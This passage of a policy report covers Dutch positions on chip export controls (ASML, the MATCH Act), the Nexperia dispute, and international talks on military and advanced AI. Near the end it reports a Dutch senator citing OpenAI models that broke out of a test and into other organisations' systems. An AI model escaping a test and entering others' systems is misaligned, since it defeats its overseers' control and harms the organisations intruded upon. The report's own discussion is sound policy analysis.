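The bill's sponsors argue that American controls achieve little while China can buy similar equipment from America's allies. A House committee found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, 39% of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that without foreign machines China could not make its own advanced chips for years. John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, says that ASML is helping its future competitors, because China will use the machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out.

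The Dutch government already restricts the same machines and objects mainly to the method of the US MATCH Act, because it wants to decide for itself and judge each case separately. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. Prime minister Rob Jetten still expected a compromise in late September, but by 2 December he was calling the bill "extremely unwise", and he then announced a direct appeal to Congress. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies must agree on controls.

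This is a serious objection, though the Netherlands has not made these decisions entirely freely. American pressure preceded both the EUV refusal and the 2023 rule. The MATCH Act would go further by setting a deadline and a penalty, and the Dutch minister could no longer approve a sale.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects domestic lithography machines to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

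China regards the bill as an attempt to impose American law on other countries. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) cites rules of 7 April 2026 that allow Beijing to take countermeasures against such laws. China has also threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then have to break either American or Chinese rules.

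### What the evidence supports

The bill would cost ASML a lot of money, but estimates differ because they measure different losses. Servicing in China brings in an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, roughly 3% to 4% of ASML's 2025 revenue. Dassen has estimated that a full servicing ban would reduce revenue by 14% to 15%, which presumably includes lost machine sales. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

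ASML can absorb such a loss more easily than it could have in 2025. It expects China's share of sales to fall to about 20% this year. Demand for AI chips elsewhere brought it record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). This weakens the commercial argument against the bill, although the loss would still run to billions.

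The effect on China is harder to predict. A ban on new machines would work slowly, because CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A servicing ban would probably hurt sooner. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Chinese engineers might shorten that setback by taking some machines apart for spares or copying components. If IO+'s estimate is roughly right, the House amendment on servicing weakened the part of the bill most likely to slow Chinese production.

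China's chip export figures are a poor guide to whether the controls have failed. Exports reached $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, 103.9% more than a year earlier, but the average value per unit rose by 95.8%, so the number of chips grew by only about 4%. The figures also include ordinary chips and the output of foreign-owned factories, and they are little help in judging how many advanced AI chips China can make.

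ASML's warning about Chinese competitors is plausible but hard to test. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the required light but had not yet produced working chips. China started that work under the existing controls and would probably continue it whether or not the MATCH Act passed. A full ban would still give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy unproven domestic machines, and the manufacturers of those machines would learn from their use. The bill might therefore slow Chinese chip production for a few years but strengthen ASML's Chinese competitors afterwards. How Congress should weigh these effects depends largely on how much it thinks the next few years of AI development matter.

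### Nexperia and the Goods Availability Act

In 2025 the Dutch government used a different tool to keep chip technology from moving to China. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes huge numbers of simple, non-AI chips, many of them for cars. Dutch officials feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving knowledge and production capacity out of Europe.

Export licensing could not prevent this, because it covers specific goods and technology that cross a border. On 30 September 2025, economics minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. No minister had used it in this way before. Nexperia could continue normal production, but for one year it could not move assets, intellectual property, activities or staff without his approval, and he could block or reverse harmful decisions.

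Nexperia's managers had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. In early October the court suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, so carmakers around the world soon warned of shortages. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after the American and Chinese presidents met. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

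The suspension did not affect the court's measures. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company and left them in place. The conflict then spread to other courts:

- Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others over the Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). A court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries.
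- Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that it accuses them of setting up a competing supply chain in China.
- On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

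The minister could control decisions made in Nijmegen but not the factories in China on which the company depended. China exploited that dependence within four days, which makes Dutch concern about retaliation over ASML more credible.

### Computing and language models at home

The Netherlands is much more important as a supplier of chipmaking machines than as a developer of AI, and its public investment in AI is modest. AiNed, the national AI programme, received about €205 million for its first phase from a government growth fund and spends it on research, training and adoption by companies. The ministry of economic affairs gave €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model built by the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. The developers began training the model in 2025, using only data they have a legal right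 to use, and planned a first release for 2026. They train it on Snellius, the national supercomputer in Amsterdam, which opened in 2021, cost about €20 million and later received extra AI chips. The government, the region and the EU plan to spend about €200 million on a larger facility in Groningen, an AI factory that combines a supercomputer with a centre that helps companies and researchers use it. The EU selected the project in October 2025, and the organisers aimed to have the supercomputer running in 2027.

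## How Dutch diplomats negotiate rules for military and advanced AI

The Dutch government has no means of influencing military AI comparable to ASML's machines, so it mainly tries to get other states to agree on rules. It started the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits in The Hague, which cover every military use of AI, from logistics to targeting, and produce voluntary texts. A Dutch ambassador also chaired talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) from 2024 to 2026. These talks cover only autonomous weapons, and states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

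### Three summits and three voluntary texts

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit together with South Korea, which hosted the second in Seoul. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña. Companies, researchers and campaign groups attend alongside governments, but only governments endorse the final text.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
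| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| What it asks of states | Keep humans accountable, draw up national strategies, share good practice | Follow 20 points, including human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Put the principles into practice through testing, training and national policies |
| Endorsements | More than 50 (count of February 2026) | More than 60 (count of February 2026) | 40 in late February 2026, 45 by July |
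| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

The February counts come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The official list, the REAIM 2026 Summit's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), shows that five more states had joined by July. About two thirds of the 45 endorsing states are European. Ukraine endorsed the text, but Russia, Israel and India did not. Since 85 states attended the summit, the low number reflects reluctance to sign more than lack of interest in the subject.

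China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of the passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The A Coruña text left out human control over nuclear decisions and China still did not endorse it, so the nuclear passage was probably not the only obstacle.

The American position changed more. The United States launched its own declaration on responsible military AI at the 2023 summit, but that work stopped when the Trump administration took office in 2025. According to Just Security, the US military's AI strategy of January 2026 rejects "utopian idealism" and sets no limit on AI beyond "any lawful use". The Netherlands and South Korea can continue the summits without the two powers, but the texts then do little to restrain the armed forces that matter most.

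To give the summits more substance, the Dutch government also set up an international expert commission with a two-year mandate, which published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. RSIS found only two of the report's five core recommendations in the A Coruña text: to base military AI on law and ethics, and to make humans responsible throughout a system's life. States left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a central network of experts, which would have cost them money or limited their freedom of action. When the summit ended, no country had offered to host a fourth.

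### Taking military AI to the General Assembly

After Seoul, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and no single state can block a resolution. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 in 2024, asking the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and civil society. In August 2025 the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process on military AI. The two countries followed with resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

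The General Assembly includes many states that stayed away from the summits, but its resolutions are not binding. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor. It objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and American forces, and argued that UN rules would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. An informal exchange of views falls far short of such a regime, but Just Security expected it to lead to a formal working group, so the United States was probably objecting to what might follow.

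### What Dutch advisers mean by human control

Dutch policy on autonomous weapons draws on two advisory bodies, the AIV for foreign policy and the CAVV for international law. They published joint reports in 2015 and 2021. In the first, they said that every autonomous weapon must remain under "meaningful human control", but they did not require a person to approve each strike. They said humans could exercise control earlier, when they choose the target and the weapon, assess the risk to civilians and decide to launch, even if nobody could recall the weapon afterwards.

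The advisers opposed a moratorium in 2015, partly because they considered it unworkable. By 2021 they wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, which operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate partially autonomous ones. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The Netherlands proposed a version of it in Geneva in 2022 with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

The approach avoids banning useful defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. But its effect depends on where states draw the line between the tiers. If "fully autonomous" means a weapon that no human directs at any stage, hardly any army would want one, so a ban would change little. The rules for the second tier therefore matter more in practice.

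### How the Geneva talks reached consensus

The CCW dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons under it in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they instructed the group to formulate "elements of an instrument", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

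Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a single draft that he revised after each round, so delegations could argue about particular words instead of presenting rival proposals. They met formally for 30 days over three years, with many informal consultations in between. In September 2025, 42 states supported starting treaty talks on the basis of his draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). That number had grown to more than 70 in August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

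The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The next day foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced a consensus of 128 states, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The CCW has 128 parties in total. Consensus means that no state blocked the text, so it does not show that all 128 governments actively support it.

At a preparatory meeting days after the last week of talks, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch acknowledged that every delegation had made difficult concessions, but called the result "monumental".

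### What the text covers

The non-binding report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This excludes a drone whose pilot picks each target, but would include one that searches an area for radar stations and attacks them by itself. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), made clear that a system still meets the definition if a human has set the type of target in advance.

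Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The adopted text refers to components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegations that the meaning was the same, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, a sensor may supply data to different weapons at different times. Under the looser wording, states might have to treat that sensor as part of a weapon and review its legality, even though it was not designed for attacks. Negotiators will probably have to revisit the wording.

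The draft of July 2026 followed the two-tier structure. It prohibited weapons that cannot be used lawfully, including those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It required human judgement and control for all others. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, lists the main measures. The right-hand column applies them to an invented drone attack on tanks.

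| Measure in the draft | Example |
|---|---|
| A human in a responsible chain of command assesses legal and ethical limits | An officer checks whether civilians are using the road |
| Users restrict targets, time, area and number of attacks | Tanks only, for one hour, within 20 square kilometres, with at most five strikes |
| Only a human can change the targets or the mission | The drones cannot add lorries to their target list |
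| Users can deactivate or neutralise the system | The operator can call off the attack |

The draft also called for realistic testing, predictable and explainable systems, and measures against bias. In den Bosch said that the adopted text still specifies how humans exercise judgement and control, and covers responsibility for a weapon's use and risks throughout its life.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identified two serious gaps. One was the lack of a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and fears that police forces and armed groups would also acquire such weapons.

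The draft also no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object. But a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and an autonomous weapon could strike it after the troops have left. Both of the ICRC's proposals would add clear limits to the laws of war, while much of the draft's list of prohibitions repeats those laws.

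### What the November conference agreed

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 21 November 2026 with Julien Thöni of Switzerland presiding. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such an agreement. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and that the talks ended after four in the morning.

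The states agreed to the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. Some had refused the word "negotiate", Thöni said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The states did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. They kept the consensus rule, so those that opposed a treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

This is more than another round of discussion, because the states now have to deliver a product within a set period. But the choice of verb lets opponents argue that they never agreed to negotiate a treaty. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair.

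### Voluntary rules or a binding treaty

The case for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. The United Kingdom argued in September that the CCW brings together the legal, military and technical expertise that rules on weapons need. Russia says moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. If the United States, Russia and China have all allowed a text to pass, other governments can also cite it against them later. Governments can agree on voluntary texts faster, and those texts can cover uses that are not weapons, such as software that recommends targets to a human.

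Campaigners answer that the technology is moving even faster. Armies already use autonomous functions in combat, and Stop Killer Robots says that delaying a treaty puts civilians at risk. Austria adds that without shared legal rules, each country will interpret the existing ones differently. A treaty would also require the states that join it to change their laws and practices, whereas endorsing a summit text does not.

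Russia sees no need for new restrictions on autonomous weapons because the laws of war already apply to them. It also argues that these weapons can reduce harm and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia has a point about the prohibitions in the text that repeat existing law. But existing law does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own or how many it may attack. Shared limits on these would be the text's most useful addition, and they would be lost if each army set its own.

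The United States has long preferred non-binding commitments, and in 2021 it proposed a code of conduct instead of a treaty. Its current objections to UN rules on military AI are broader and concern sovereignty and innovation. Neither supporters nor opponents of a treaty have solved the problem of verifying compliance. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so inspectors could hardly tell them apart from the outside.

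States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine ban greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, since many armies see these weapons as essential to defence.

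The General Assembly is the most obvious alternative, because a majority there could start negotiations. Treaty talks on weapons would affect the other Dutch initiative, on military AI in general, because states are unlikely to accept a second formal process alongside them, according to Just Security. The Netherlands might then have to merge the two subjects or postpone the broader one.

### Advanced civilian AI

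On civilian AI, the Netherlands mostly works through larger groups. In negotiations on the EU's AI Act, it argued for strong protection of fundamental rights, a concern that the benefits scandal had made hard to ignore. In November 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the declaration of the Bletchley summit in Britain, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which the European Commission negotiated and signed for the EU, is binding but lets states choose how to apply it to companies.

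In December 2024 the Dutch security services AIVD and MIVD and the counterterrorism coordinator NCTV judged that AI escaping human control was not yet a threat to national security and that the chance of it becoming one was very small. They expected the danger to come mainly from people who misuse AI.

In September 2026, 21 countries called for stronger oversight of AI. That month Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* whether the government would revise the intelligence services' judgement after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into other organisations' systems. The questions also exposed a legal problem. A draft intelligence law defines the AIVD's security task as investigating people and organisations, but an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended.

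Two groups founded by Dutch campaigners want governments to go much further. Otto Barten started the Existential Risk Observatory in 2021 to inform the public and politicians about risks of human extinction. The Observatory proposes a treaty under which states would stop dangerous training once AI safety institutes judged that loss of control was near. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organises protests and wants an international halt to training the most powerful models until developers can prove them safe. The Dutch government has adopted neither proposal, and it is hard to trace any of its decisions to either group.
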